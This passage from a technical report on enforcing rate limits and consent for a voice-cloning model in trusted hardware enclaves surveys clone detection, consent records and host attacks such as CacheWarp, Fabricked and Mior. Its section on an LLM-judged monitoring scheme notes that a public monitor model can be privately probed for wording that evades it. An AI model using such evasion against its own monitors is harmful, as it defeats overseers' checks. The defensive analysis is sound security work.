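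Signal runs one such group in each of three clouds, using Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP and AWS Nitro. A PIN guess needs an answer from all three, and each group deletes its part of the user's key after a set number of answers. An attacker who defeats two types of hardware still faces the limit on the third. Recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds, and the servers cost $0.0025 per user per year. When the paper appeared, millions of people were using a first version. This deployment is good evidence that a rate limit in enclaves can work on a large scale, although a lifetime limit on PIN guesses is easier to keep than a daily one. A lifetime limit needs no clock, and if all the machines in a group fail, the secret is lost along with the count that protects it.

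### Copies that share a counter

A monotonic counter does not necessarily prevent cloning. Briongos and colleagues examined 72 published SGX applications and found 14 that an attacker could exploit by running clones. Eleven of these had no protection against forking. The other three used monotonic counters, which protected them from rollback but not from clones. Seven of the 14 vulnerable applications never saved any state, so their developers had no reason to think about rollback. Databases did worst, with 9 of the 14 databases vulnerable, mostly because clones could show different users different versions of the same data.

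The study shows that people who know about rollback can still overlook cloning. It doesn't show that a fifth of commercial products have this flaw, because many of the 72 projects are academic prototypes. The researchers worked mainly from design documents and left out projects that had none.

Each copy of the voice-cloning tool has to raise the counter before every clip, or every reserved block, and check that the new value is exactly one higher than its own last value. If the tool checked the counter only at start-up, ten copies could start together while the counter and the file both stood at 7. All ten would pass the check, and each would then serve 20 clips from its own memory. With the repeated check, the first copy to raise the counter gets 8 and continues. The second gets 9 instead of 8, which means another copy is running, so it stops. Nimble makes the same check when a program states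 the expected position.

For SGX machines without counters, the same researchers built CloneBuster, which detects clones through the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that all programs on the chip share. Each enclave repeatedly fills a particular part of the cache and times how long it takes to read the data back. A clone uses the same part and pushes the data out, which makes reading slower. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, even with another program using the cache heavily, and it adds about 800 lines of code. But it can only find clones on the same machine, so if the key server gives the model's key to enclaves on five machines, each may keep a separate count without CloneBuster detecting it.

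### Building the protection into firmware

Wilde and colleagues put the missing protections into the TEE itself. They built their toolkit, Keyfort, for RISC-V, an open processor design, with cars in mind. A driver might want to bypass a software speed limit or use a subscription feature without paying, so the attacker is the machine's owner, as with the voice-cloning tool.

Keyfort extends the security monitor, the trusted firmware that starts and stops enclaves. The monitor records the latest version of each program and blocks older ones from starting. It allows a newer version only through the official update procedure, which transfers the old version's state and ensures that the two versions never run at the same time. It also limits how many copies of a program can run at once, normally to one. It provides monotonic counters that belong to the program rather than to one version, so an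 update doesn't reset them.

The attestation report includes the version number and the limit on copies, so the voice-cloning developer's key server could refuse any machine that allows more than one copy.

The overhead is small. On a RISC-V development board, using a counter added at most 1.63% to the time to save or load a small file, and less than 0.01% for a one-megabyte file. Updating an enclave interrupted its service for less than 10 milliseconds when its state was 16 kilobytes or smaller. The toolkit adds about 750 lines of trusted code, 160 of them for versions, clones and counters. Keyfort can also measure how long an enclave has been running. This clock stops whenever the enclave does, so it suits a feature priced per minute but not a daily limit.

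Keyfort's counters are only as safe as the storage where the firmware keeps them. Many phones and cars have flash storage with a small area that resists replay, and Keyfort is designed to use it. Without such storage, the protection would last only until the next restart, when an attacker could roll back the monitor's own records. Keyfort also needs the firmware's maker to include it. A licensee renting an Intel or AMD confidential virtual machine can't add it, so for now the developer has to use an outside service such as Nimble or keep the count itself.

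### Letting the relying party count

The developer of the voice-cloning tool already runs a key server and could run a counter there too. Before releasing a clip, the enclave sends the server the account's name and a nonce. The server looks up today's count, adds one and signs its permission together with the nonce. The server doesn't need to receive the script or the voice. The licensee has no copy of the count, so it can't restore an old one. All clones of the enclave share the same count, and the server's clock determines when the day ends.

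This requires one exchange of messages for each clip, and the tool stops working if the connection fails. The server can reduce both problems by granting clips in blocks, as in the reservation scheme above. It encrypts each grant with a temporary key that exists only in the memory of one running enclave. If the licensee restarts the enclave, the key and the unused clips are lost. With a block of 20, an enclave could work offline for most of a day.

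None of the counters in this section can verify that each account belongs to a different person. If the licensee manages its own customer accounts, it can register one customer under ten names and give that customer 200 clips a day without attacking anything. To prevent this, the developer would have to issue the accounts itself or also limit the licensee's total.

If the developer hosts the voice model, its server sees every request and can enforce the limit without an enclave. But Connell and colleagues note that such a limit restricts outsiders and not the provider. Signal uses enclaves because it wants the PIN limit to apply to Signal itself and its cloud companies.

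### Rate proofs and anonymous tokens

A server that counts requests has to recognise the same user each time, which is bad for privacy. Instead, the user's device can keep the count and prove it. Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues designed *CACTI* (2021) to spare people from CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. An enclave on the user's computer records when the user performs an action, such as creating an account. When a website requests a "rate-proof", the enclave signs one showing that the user has not done this too often in a given period. The signature proves that it comes from a genuine enclave without revealing which one. Creating and checking a proof took less than a quarter of a second in total and used over 98% less bandwidth than a CAPTCHA.

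An earlier system, *Not-a-Bot* (Gummadi, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2009), keeps no long-term count. It uses a small trusted program that runs beneath the operating system and can be verified using a TPM. The program marks an email or web request as human only if someone pressed a key or moved the mouse shortly beforehand, so malicious software can send marked messages only about as fast as the computer's owner types and clicks. Using records of 328 people's keyboard and mouse activity, the researchers estimated that the system would remove more than 92% of the spam that got past a well-tuned filter, without blocking any genuine email.

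Both systems aim to slow down abuse by large numbers of computers, so an approximate limit is good enough. They would suit the voice-cloning tool less well, because someone with five laptops would get five allowances. The user would also be the laptop's operator, and could use any of the rollback attacks described above on a count stored there.

Anonymous tokens protect privacy while keeping the count on a server. Each morning, the user's device creates 20 random serial numbers and disguises them mathematically. The developer's server checks the account, signs the 20 disguised numbers and refuses to sign any more that day. The device then removes the disguise, and the signatures remain valid. To make a clip, the user hands over one signed number, called a token. The server checks the signature and records the serial number so that nobody can use it twice, but it can't tell which account the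 token came from. Changing the signing key every day stops users from saving up tokens. The IETF standardised a system of this type, called Privacy Pass, in 2024. Users can still give or sell tokens to one another, so the system limits the total number of clips more reliably than the number each person makes.

An enclave could check a token's signature offline, but it would also need a list of the tokens already used. If that list were on the licensee's disk, the licensee could restore an earlier copy and reuse every token added to the list since then.

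## Checking consent inside an enclave

The enclave only has to track its own actions to enforce the rate limit, but consent depends on the speaker, who may never use the licensee's machine. Before cloning a voice, the enclave needs evidence that the speaker agreed, that they agreed to this use of their voice, and that they haven't changed their mind since, but it can only partly verify each of these.

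| What has to be true | What the enclave can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker agreed | A valid signature covers this voice sample | Whether the signer is the speaker, or understood the request |
| The agreement covers this use | The signed terms match the licensee, the script and the date | What the customer does with the finished clip |
| The speaker hasn't withdrawn | A recent signed statement confirms the consent | Whether the withdrawal reached the service that signs these statements |
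| The recording is genuine | Nobody has altered it since the speaker signed | Whether a person spoke it into a microphone |

### What a consent record has to contain

A usable consent record ties the agreement to one recording and one purpose. It could take this form:

c = (Hash(v), L, p, t)

Here v is the voice sample, L the licensee, p the permitted purpose and t the expiry date. The speaker signs c with a private key, probably stored on their phone. When a request arrives, the enclave hashes the sample it is about to clone and compares the result with Hash(v). It then verifies the signature, checks the other terms and refuses the request if anything doesn't match. Without the hash, a licensee could take a volunteer's genuine consent and attach it to a recording of a celebrity.

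These checks use ordinary cryptography, but it's harder to check that a clip will be used for a purpose the speaker agreed to. If the speaker agreed to read 12 chapters of a novel, the record can list the hashes of those chapters, and the enclave can reject any other script. If the speaker agreed to "audiobooks but not advertising", the enclave needs a classifier, which will make mistakes, as the fraud filter does. If the speaker ruled out political broadcasts, the enclave can't enforce that once a clip has left it.

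### Whether the signer is the speaker

A licensee could create a key pair, sign a record in a stranger's name and pass every check above, so someone has to vouch that a key belongs to a particular speaker. The developer could run a consent service that checks people's identity and signs their public keys, and could put the service's public key in the enclave's measured code. The guarantee is then only as reliable as the identity checks, which happen outside the enclave.

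The service could also ask the speaker to read out a random sentence, and a speaker-recognition model in the enclave would compare that recording with the voice sample. This would stop someone who has only old recordings of the victim. It would do much less against someone with another voice-cloning program, which can read the random sentence in the victim's voice. A microphone that signed its own recordings wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker could play the cloned voice to it through a loudspeaker.

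### Confirming on a phone's trusted screen

A phone can at least provide evidence of the text someone saw when they agreed. An ordinary app can't do this reliably, because malicious software could display "Play a sample?" while sending the phone a consent record to sign.

Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes a feature that addresses this on supported phones running Android 9 or later. Protected code takes over the screen and asks the user to approve a message, and it is designed to work even if an attacker controls Android's kernel. If the user approves, the phone signs the displayed text and any extra data from the app. For the voice-cloning tool, the text could name the licensee, the book and the expiry date, and the extra data could be the hash of the voice sample. Android Developers' *Android Protected Confirmation* tells the relying party to check the signature,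 the key's certificate chain and a flag showing that the key requires trusted confirmation.

The feature needs trusted firmware for the phone's display driver, because a compromised driver could hide the message. If the user confirms with a physical button, the Android Open Source Project requires that no component under the kernel's control can send a signal down the button's wire, because malware could otherwise fake a press. Even then, the signature shows only that someone holding the phone approved the text. The voice recording still passes through ordinary Android software.

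Phone makers and app developers never adopted the feature widely. Johnson explained in *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* that each manufacturer had to maintain its own screen code inside the TEE, which was expensive, and that few app developers used the feature. According to the technology blog KOCPC, the Android expert Mishaal Rahman reported in January 2024 that Google had removed the feature from Android's hardware layer the month before. *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, a code change in the Android variant OmniROM, removed the deprecation notice to "fix inadvertent partial deprecation". The feature's formal status is therefore unclear, but the voice-cloning developer can't count on speakers' phones supporting it.

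As a substitute, Johnson suggests a key that the phone unlocks only after its user authenticates, for example with a fingerprint. Such keys are more common but, as Johnson acknowledges, less secure. They give evidence that the phone's owner was present, but not of what was on the screen.

### Attaching terms of use to data

Access control decides who can see data, and usage control also limits what they do with it afterwards. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PrivacyGuard*, were responding to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a company harvested 87 million Facebook profiles without the users' consent. In their system, the owner of some data publishes signed terms on a blockchain, a public record that no single party can rewrite:

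P = {data, operation, price, consumer}

In one example, a patient lets one urologist run one analysis on their radiology data. The data stay encrypted in the cloud. When the urologist asks for the analysis, software acting for the patient sends the decryption key only to an enclave whose measurement matches the published terms. The enclave returns the result and erases the data and the key. Only the patient can cancel the terms, using a function called Revoke.

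Xiao and colleagues tested this with Intel SGX and the Ethereum blockchain in a simulated data market with up to 160 owners. Publishing an owner's terms cost about 13 cents at 2019 prices. Training a small neural network took roughly three to four times as long in the enclave as outside it, a slowdown they attributed partly to their imperfect adaptation of the program. The experiment shows that the parts work together, but it provides little evidence about dishonest participants, because the researchers assumed that owners would not deliberately supply false data.

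PrivacyGuard also defines a use as a program, which suits medical statistics better than voice cloning. The same voice-cloning program can read a bedtime story or a fake plea for bail money, so approving the program doesn't limit its purpose. The consent record has to restrict the script as well. PrivacyGuard then lets the buyer do whatever they like with the result, which is tolerable for an average over many patients but not for a cloned voice, because the speaker wants to control the voice itself.

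Google has since put usage control into production. In the design from *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), a phone encrypts its data and binds it to an access policy that lists which programs may process it and how many times. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a key service that runs in TEEs and releases decryption keys only to those programs. The service keeps the keys and the record of past uses in the same memory, so an operator who wipes the record to get more uses also destroys the keys. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used this system to train models for Google's Android keyboard, including a Japanese model trained on 17.8 million uploads.

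This is good evidence that keys tied to terms of use can work on a large scale, but it is not evidence about consent, because the phone's software accepts the policy and the owner never has to read it. *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) argues that policies should stay simple enough for people to interpret, but it is referring to outside researchers who check the guarantees.

Cheu and colleagues also acknowledge that the key service doesn't stop someone from submitting data from fake participants. Their system limits the damage by adding random noise to its aggregate results, so that no single upload has much influence. In voice cloning, however, one forged consent is enough to cause harm. There seems to be no published evidence from a deployed voice-cloning service that checks a speaker's consent in an enclave, and none on how often such a check would accept a forgery.

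### Making both parties sign the scope

In Google's system, the company writes the policy. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes that an AI company and its customers both sign the policy. The company may want to search customers' chats for signs of misuse, but the customers can't tell whether it is also searching for their political views. Some therefore insist that the company keep no chats, which prevents it from spotting a series of messages that are dangerous only in combination.

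*Auditor-in-a-Box*, a post by one of the paper's authors, explains the procedure:

1. The company and the customer sign a Plan, which sets out the permitted queries and the form of the output.
2. An enclave creates a key pair, and the company encrypts each chat with the public key and stores only the encrypted version.
3. To search the chats, the company sends the enclave the Plan, the encrypted chats and a query.
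4. An open-source language model checks the query against the Plan, and the enclave rejects it if it is out of scope.
5. Otherwise, the enclave runs the query and releases only the agreed output.

Changing the scope requires new signatures from both parties.

The prototype runs in a real confidential virtual machine. In its example, a user uploads a batch of chats, and the company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The enclave releases the totals only if they pass a filter for personal details and meet a minimum group size of three. *Auditor-in-a-Box* gives no figures for how often the language model judges queries or chats correctly. It also lists serious gaps in the demonstration: anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, a restart may erase the Plans, and nobody with a motive to break the system has tried to.

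Its main weakness is that a language model decides what is in scope. The model is public, so the company can privately search for wording that gets past it, just as a licensee can with a public fraud filter. The post suggests choosing at random among several models, or letting each party add a secret filter of its own. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes a related auditing system that relies partly on detecting manipulation afterwards, since any text planted to mislead its auditor would appear in a signed transcript.

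A party that the model wrongly flags can appeal by correcting the data or proposing a second query that would clear it. A public log records failed appeals, so repeated attempts to find a loophole would be publicly visible. According to the post, this process makes it safer to use a stricter classifier, which flags more innocent chats but misses fewer dangerous ones.

The strongest protection is to restrict the output. Ordinary code can limit each answer to a single yes or no, whatever the language model does. But 1,000 queries could release 1,000 answers, so the Plan must also limit the number of answers.

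This doesn't rule out the company reading the chats elsewhere. It has them in readable form when its chatbot answers them, and it could keep a second copy. The post recommends that human auditors inspect the company's systems and return periodically. A reader commenting on *Auditor-in-a-Box* objected that the parties could also tamper with the data they submit, and suggested letting the enclave query the data centre directly.

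The voice-cloning tool could also use the joint signature. If the speaker and the licensee both sign a plan for 12 chapters, the licensee can't add a thirteenth alone. But a signed plan remains valid even if the speaker changes their mind, so cancelling it requires another mechanism.

### A withdrawal that the host hides

Suppose a speaker consents on Monday and withdraws on Wednesday, and the consent service sends the enclave a signed notice. The notice has to pass through the licensee's host, which can drop it. *Retained Encrypted Search with Certified Split Joins* (2026), a design for searching encrypted data, assumes a host that controls message delivery and can replay or omit messages. Monday's consent record is still genuine, so an enclave that stops only when it receives a withdrawal notice will keep cloning the voice. Saving a list of withdrawals on the host's disk doesn't help either,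 because the host can restore an older list.

The enclave should instead require regular confirmation. Before cloning a voice, it sends the consent service a nonce, and the service replies with a signed statement that contains the nonce and confirms that the consent is still valid. If the host blocks either message, the enclave does not make the clip.

To avoid asking the service before every clip, the enclave could treat each statement as valid for an hour. It should start the hour when it sends the nonce, not when the reply arrives, so that a host that holds the reply back for 40 minutes gets only 20 minutes of use from it. After a restart, the enclave has to ask again. Because the service can't answer before the enclave sends the nonce, these rules let the licensee use the voice for at most an hour after the withdrawal.

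Withholding a key can have a similar effect. In *Sharing without Showing* (2024), people keep their own decryption keys and give them only to an enclave whose code they have checked. A speaker could withdraw by withholding the key, but their phone would have to be online whenever the licensee started the tool. The consent service could instead hold the key and delete it when the speaker withdraws. Every encrypted copy of the voice on the licensee's disk, old or new, would then be useless. An enclave already running would still have the key in memory, so it would need the hourly check too.

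Google's key service deletes keys on a schedule and refuses to decrypt data for a program whose output would outlast the keys. The same rule could prevent the voice-cloning enclave from saving a numerical description of a voice for longer than the speaker allowed. But Cheu and colleagues say that outsiders can't verify the deletion deadline, because the service has no trusted clock and relies on the operator's. They argue that the operator has a reason to keep the clock accurate, since phones won't upload data if the time is badly wrong. That reasoning wouldn't hold for a licensee that already has all the voices it wants, because it would lose nothing by stopping the clock. The developer should therefore run the key service itself.

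According to Daly and colleagues, a keyboard user's data stays out of training if the user opts out or the key expires. Neither is the same as withdrawing a particular upload on request, so even this large deployment does not test that kind of withdrawal.

The withdrawal also has to reach the consent service. If the speaker can withdraw only through the licensee's website, the licensee can ignore the request, and the service will keep confirming the consent even though it is working correctly. Speakers therefore need a direct way to contact the service, and a signed receipt in case of a later dispute. Clips that customers have already downloaded will remain in circulation after a withdrawal.

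## Attacks by the host's software: side channels and corrupted start-up

Every rule described so far depends on the TEE keeping the host out. A licensee of the voice-cloning tool can try to break that protection with software alone. Some attacks let the host read the enclave's secrets, while others let it change the enclave's data or start a different program under the approved measurement.

The host is much better placed to attack an enclave than a hacker on the internet. It decides when the enclave runs and can interrupt it at any moment. It manages the enclave's memory, so it handles the page fault whenever the enclave needs a page that isn't available. It can run its own programs on the same chip, sharing caches with the enclave, and read the chip's performance counters and power meters. It can also restart the enclave with the same input thousands of times and average out the noise in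 its measurements.

A side channel leaks information through timing, caches, ciphertext patterns or power use instead of through a program's output. *Obelix* (2025) notes that TEE vendors treat most side-channel attacks as out of scope and leave the defence to whoever writes the enclave's code. The developer of the voice-cloning tool would therefore be responsible for defending against these attacks.

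### Watching what the enclave does

The host can make a page of memory temporarily unavailable. When the enclave next tries to use that page, the processor stops the enclave and reports to the host which page it was, but not what the page contains. By repeating this, the host gets a list of the pages the enclave used, in order.

Suppose the fraud filter is a public language model that runs on the processor. It starts by looking up each word fragment of the script in a table. If each entry holds 4,096 two-byte numbers, it fills 8 kilobytes, or two standard pages. The licensee can work out the table's layout from the public model, so the list of pages the enclave used shows which word fragments were in the script.

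The host can get a finer view by single-stepping the enclave, which means setting a timer to interrupt it after every instruction. The host then counts or times the instructions to work out which path the program took. In *CounterSEVeillance*, Gast, Weissteiner and colleagues read the processor's performance counters at each step, which revealed decisions that depended on secret data inside AMD confidential virtual machines.

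Intel has made single-stepping harder. SGX enclaves can now detect interruptions and respond to them, and TDX lets a random number of instructions run after an interrupt. Neither defence is complete. According to *Obelix*, some older processors don't get the SGX protection. *AEX-NStep* (2025) describes attacks on SGX that count interrupts statistically, without needing to stop after exactly one instruction. *Obelix* found no proposed countermeasure for AMD's SEV or Arm's CCA.

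Power use can also leak secrets. AMD describes an attack called PowerHooK, in which the host makes the processor repeat part of the enclave's program speculatively until a faint power signal becomes clear enough to recover bytes of an encryption key. AMD considers it a new way to exploit known weaknesses and says it requires access to a particular power-reporting interface.

Developers can defend against many of these attacks by writing code whose timing and memory use don't depend on secrets. This is practical for a short piece of encryption code, but much harder for a whole speech model.

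### Reading patterns in encrypted memory

AMD's memory encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext:

C = E(k, a, m)

Here k is the enclave's key, a the address, m the data and C the ciphertext that the host sees. If C changes and later returns to an earlier value, the host knows that m did too. A variable that is either "yes" or "no" has only two ciphertexts, so the host can track its changes without decrypting it. Constant-time code doesn't prevent this, because the leak comes from the stored values.

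Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, went further by getting the system to re-encrypt an enclave's data at addresses they chose. By comparing the results, they recovered kernel memory, encryption keys and passwords. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, also list CipherSteal, an attack that used ciphertext patterns to steal the input of neural networks protected by a TEE. For a voice-cloning tool, that input would be the script and the voice sample.

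AMD's recent chips have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory. The developer's key server should require the feature on chips that support it.

### Stealing a key with speculative execution

In 2018, Foreshadow stole an attestation key from Intel's SGX by exploiting speculative execution, in which a processor works ahead on a guess and discards the result if the guess was wrong. The discarded work leaves traces in the cache, which Foreshadow used to read the memory of enclaves, including the Intel enclave that signs attestation reports. In 2020, SGAxe showed that attackers could steal an attestation key through a different flaw, even on machines with the Foreshadow fixes.

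Someone who steals an attestation key can write a report on an ordinary computer, giving the approved measurement, the key server's nonce and their own public key, and sign it with the stolen key. The signature is genuine, so the server sends them the key to the voice model. To protect users' privacy, SGX signatures at the time also hid which machine had signed, so a thief with one key could impersonate almost any genuine SGX machine until Intel revoked that key.

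The latest attack on AMD, *SKYFALL* (CVE-2026-40671), became public in November 2026. To find data in its cache quickly, an AMD processor guesses the location from a short hash of the address. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly work with data from the wrong one. AMD had fixed some such leaks in 2025, but the researchers found that the processor also hashes physical and internal addresses, which the earlier fixes didn't fully cover.

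According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the host deliberately makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has cached part of the machine's saved state, and it doesn't clear it afterwards. The researchers recovered a disk-encryption key this way, but they had changed the test machine's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to single-step the machine to the right moment, which the researchers say is possible. They also recovered AMD's decrypted microcode, which helps others look for further flaws.

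### Which leaks end a rule

A leak can end enforcement of a policy altogether if it exposes a key. Leaking a customer's script harms the customer, but the fraud filter still checks the script and the count still goes up.

| What leaks from the voice-cloning enclave | Do the rules still hold? | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| A script or voice sample | Yes, but the customer or speaker loses privacy | Require the patch |
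| A secret fraud filter | It still checks every script, but the licensee can search privately for wording that passes | Replace the filter |
| The sealing key | The licensee can write any clip count it likes to its own disk | Keep the count on the developer's server |
| The voice model or its decryption key | No, because the licensee can run the model without the enclave | Nothing, for that version of the model |
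| The attestation key | No, because a fake enclave can obtain the model's key | Revoke the attestation key, though copies of the model remain |

Someone protecting medical records would rank these differently, since the leaked record is itself the harm. The voice-cloning developer should spend most of its effort on the few moments when the enclave handles a key. It can use well-tested constant-time code for those operations and erase temporary keys immediately after use. The decrypted model is harder to protect because it has to stay in memory while the tool runs, but it is large, so a slow side channel would take a long time to leak all of it.

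### Changing data while the enclave runs

CacheWarp, an attack on AMD processors published in 2023, let the host undo an enclave's changes to its own data. A processor usually keeps new data in its cache before writing it to memory. The attack used a faulty instruction to discard some of this data before it reached memory, so the enclave continued with older values.

CacheWarp could undo a rate limit without a restart. The enclave raises an account's count from 19 to 20, the host discards the write, and the count is 19 again. Checking the sealed file at start-up wouldn't detect this. Keeping the count on the developer's server would protect it, but attackers could also use CacheWarp to take control of the program inside a virtual machine. They could then skip the fraud filter or copy the voice model.

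StackWarp has similar effects. Many processors run two threads on one core. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* explains that a hypervisor could set an undocumented bit on one thread to corrupt the stack pointer of an enclave on the other. The stack pointer holds the address of a program's current working data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers could use this to recover an RSA private key from a single faulty signature, get past password prompts and run code in the virtual machine's kernel. Because StackWarp needs the second thread, the developer could also refuse machines set to run two threads per core.

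The host can also send the enclave false interrupts. Shen and Qin describe two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, that exploit how the enclave's own kernel responds to these interrupts.

A more fundamental flaw let someone with control of the host load their own microcode, the low-level code that determines how a processor carries out its instructions. AMD signs each microcode update, and the processor should reject any other, but the signature check used weak cryptography (CVE-2024-56161, also called EntrySign). An enclave's isolation depends on microcode, so such an attacker could undermine that isolation whatever the developer's program did. AMD has fixed all three processor flaws with updates that raise the patch level in attestation reports.

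### Corrupting AMD's start-up

Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken SEV-SNP by attacking it before any enclave starts. While SEV-SNP starts up, a security processor on the chip, usually called the PSP, fills in the Reverse Map Table. This table records the owner of each page of memory and what that owner may do with it, and the hardware checks it at every memory access. If the host can corrupt the table during start-up, it can bypass the protection of every enclave that runs afterwards.

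*RMPocalypse* (2025) showed that this was possible on every generation of AMD processor that supported SEV-SNP. The table can't protect itself until the PSP has finished writing it, and the attack exploited a gap in coordination between the PSP and the main processor cores during that time.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) corrupted the table in a different way, through the Infinity Fabric, the network inside an AMD chip that carries data between the cores, the PSP, the memory and other devices. The BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, sets some of the network's routes. AMD tells customers not to trust the BIOS, and the PSP is supposed to check its settings. But a malicious BIOS could redirect the PSP's writes so that they never reached memory. The table then stayed largely blank, but the system still reported a successful start.

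The researchers used this to forge attestation reports and to switch on debugging in a confidential virtual machine. Tom's Hardware explains that the host could turn debugging on after the customer had checked the report, then decrypt any of the machine's memory without the machine detecting it. A genuine report would therefore not prove that the machine was still secure later.

A third attack, Schlüter and Shinde's *Staleus* (2026), needs only control of the hypervisor. It changes a setting so that the PSP uses old data from memory instead of newer data in the main processor's caches. The hypervisor can then alter the record that holds an enclave's measurement and debugging policy. The attack worked every time on the two chips tested, an AMD Zen 4 and an AMD Zen 5.

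### Mior

*Mior* (2026), from an ETH Zurich team that includes some of the same researchers, also redirects the PSP's writes, but to the memory of a graphics card that the attacker controls. The card can return whatever the PSP wrote, which matters because the team thinks the PSP checks its writes by reading them back. Start-up finishes without an error, but part of the real table remains uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself.

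The attacker needs a PCIe device, such as a graphics card, and control of the hypervisor and the BIOS. PCIe is the standard connection for add-on cards, so a server used for AI is likely to have a suitable device already. The team modified the BIOS to leave the chip's routing settings unlocked.

The Hacker News describes two tests, both of which worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. In the first, the team switched on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, then used the PSP's debugging commands to read and change the machine's memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. In the second, the team copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless one.

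With no failures in 1,000 attempts, the true failure rate under the same conditions is probably below 0.3%. But the team tested only one chip, an EPYC 9135 from the Zen 5 generation. The team considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected, but couldn't test them because it had no machine with those chips whose BIOS it could change.

For the voice-cloning developer, a copied measurement is as harmful as a stolen attestation key. The licensee starts a program that contains no filter, gives it the approved measurement and asks the key server for the model. The nonce is fresh, the signature is genuine, the chip may be on the permitted list, and the measurement matches the published source code. The server can detect the problem only from the machine's patch level.

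A licensee that owns its servers can easily meet Mior's preconditions. One that rents a virtual machine from a large cloud company controls neither the hypervisor nor the BIOS, so it would need the company's help. Requiring licensees to rent, as suggested earlier, therefore also protects against the attacks on AMD's start-up.

### Flaws in Intel TDX

Intel protects TDX with a software module that runs between the hypervisor and the enclave. Google reviewed the module in cooperation with Intel and found five vulnerabilities, described in *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026).

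The most serious one, CVE-2025-30513, involved live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. The module checked that debugging was off when it imported the machine's settings, but didn't check again at the end of the import. The host could therefore interrupt the import, turn debugging on, let the import continue, and then read everything in the machine. An attacker didn't need a second computer, because the same host could act as both the source and the destination.

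This flaw affected only virtual machines that allowed migration, and the attestation report shows whether a machine allows it. A developer who had always refused migratable machines would have been safe from the flaw even before anyone discovered it. The voice-cloning tool does not need migration, since the licensee can restart it on another machine.

The other four vulnerabilities could leak confidential memory from the TDX module. Intel fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had exploited them against its customers. The review also shows that support for migration and for virtual machines inside other virtual machines added 34,862 lines of code to the module, and therefore to the TCB, including the code with the most serious flaw.

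The number of recent attacks on AMD is only weak evidence that Intel's start-up is safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study how both companies check the chip's internal routing, but dropped Intel because its checks are proprietary and undocumented. They focused on AMD partly because it had published more. Swidowski and colleagues couldn't review the source code of Intel's start-up checks.

The Google review is also the clearest 2026 evidence that AI models help to find flaws in TEEs. The team used Google's Gemini model to analyse the module's code and NotebookLM, an AI research tool, to navigate the specifications. Conventional source-code analysis tools had produced few findings. The review's summary does not credit any of the five vulnerabilities to Gemini alone, so this is evidence of AI assisting experts who already knew where to look. Dishonest operators can use such tools too,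 which makes delaying a patch riskier.

### What is known about GPUs

Researchers have studied GPU TEEs less. *NVBleed* (2025) describes side channels in the links between NVIDIA GPUs, and *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) describes one between GPUs that share a host's memory. Timing channels like these typically reveal patterns of activity, such as how much memory a neighbour is using, rather than the data itself. They might reveal the length of a script or something about the structure of the voice model, but all three rules would still hold.

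A bigger danger comes from the processor. Forough and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's H100 depends on Intel TDX or AMD SEV-SNP for the integrity of the whole system. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the GPU encrypts its exchanges with the processor, but the enclave on the processor has to handle the unencrypted data first. A licensee who used Mior to read that enclave could copy the voice model on its way to the GPU, even if the GPU had no flaws.

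### How a repair reaches the machine

A chip maker usually repairs these flaws with new microcode or firmware. It sends the update to server makers, which build it into their own BIOS updates. The server's operator then has to install the update and usually restart the machine. In its May 2026 bulletin, AMD (2026) lists the dates when server makers received the firmware and tells customers to ask those makers for the finished update.

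Chip makers also keep flaws secret until fixes are available, so months can pass before a developer hears of one:

| Flaw | Fixes from the chip maker | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| StackWarp (AMD) | Microcode in July and October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Debugging flaw in Intel TDX | September to December 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
| Fabricked (AMD) | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |
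| SKYFALL (AMD) | Microcode on 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for November | November 2026 |
| Mior (AMD) | SEV firmware on 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | November 2026 |

The researchers told AMD about Fabricked in August 2025, eight months before the public bulletin. For the newest server chips, 139 days passed between the fix and the bulletin. A developer who raised its minimum patch level only in response to bulletins would have accepted vulnerable machines throughout that time. Mior creates the opposite problem, because its researchers published their code while AMD's platform firmware was still on its way to server makers. Fixes for embedded chips often arrive later still, and AMD planned one of their Fabricked fixes for the same month as the bulletin.

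A security update may not take effect until the machine restarts. In November 2026, Google Cloud warned about three side-channel flaws in AMD's newest server chips. According to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026), customers had to patch their operating systems and then stop and restart their virtual machines before they were protected. The warning wasn't specific to TEEs, but an enclave that runs for months without a restart could also remain vulnerable after a patch is installed.

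In ordinary computing, the operator wants the patch. A dishonest licensee wants to avoid it, and the developer can't install it on the licensee's machine. The developer can only make the patch a condition of getting the model's key. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the lowest firmware levels that rule out Fabricked:

| AMD server chips | Lowest safe SEV-SNP firmware level |
|---|---|
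| EPYC 7003 | 29, plus a flag showing that the fix is active |
| EPYC 8004 and 9004 | 28 |
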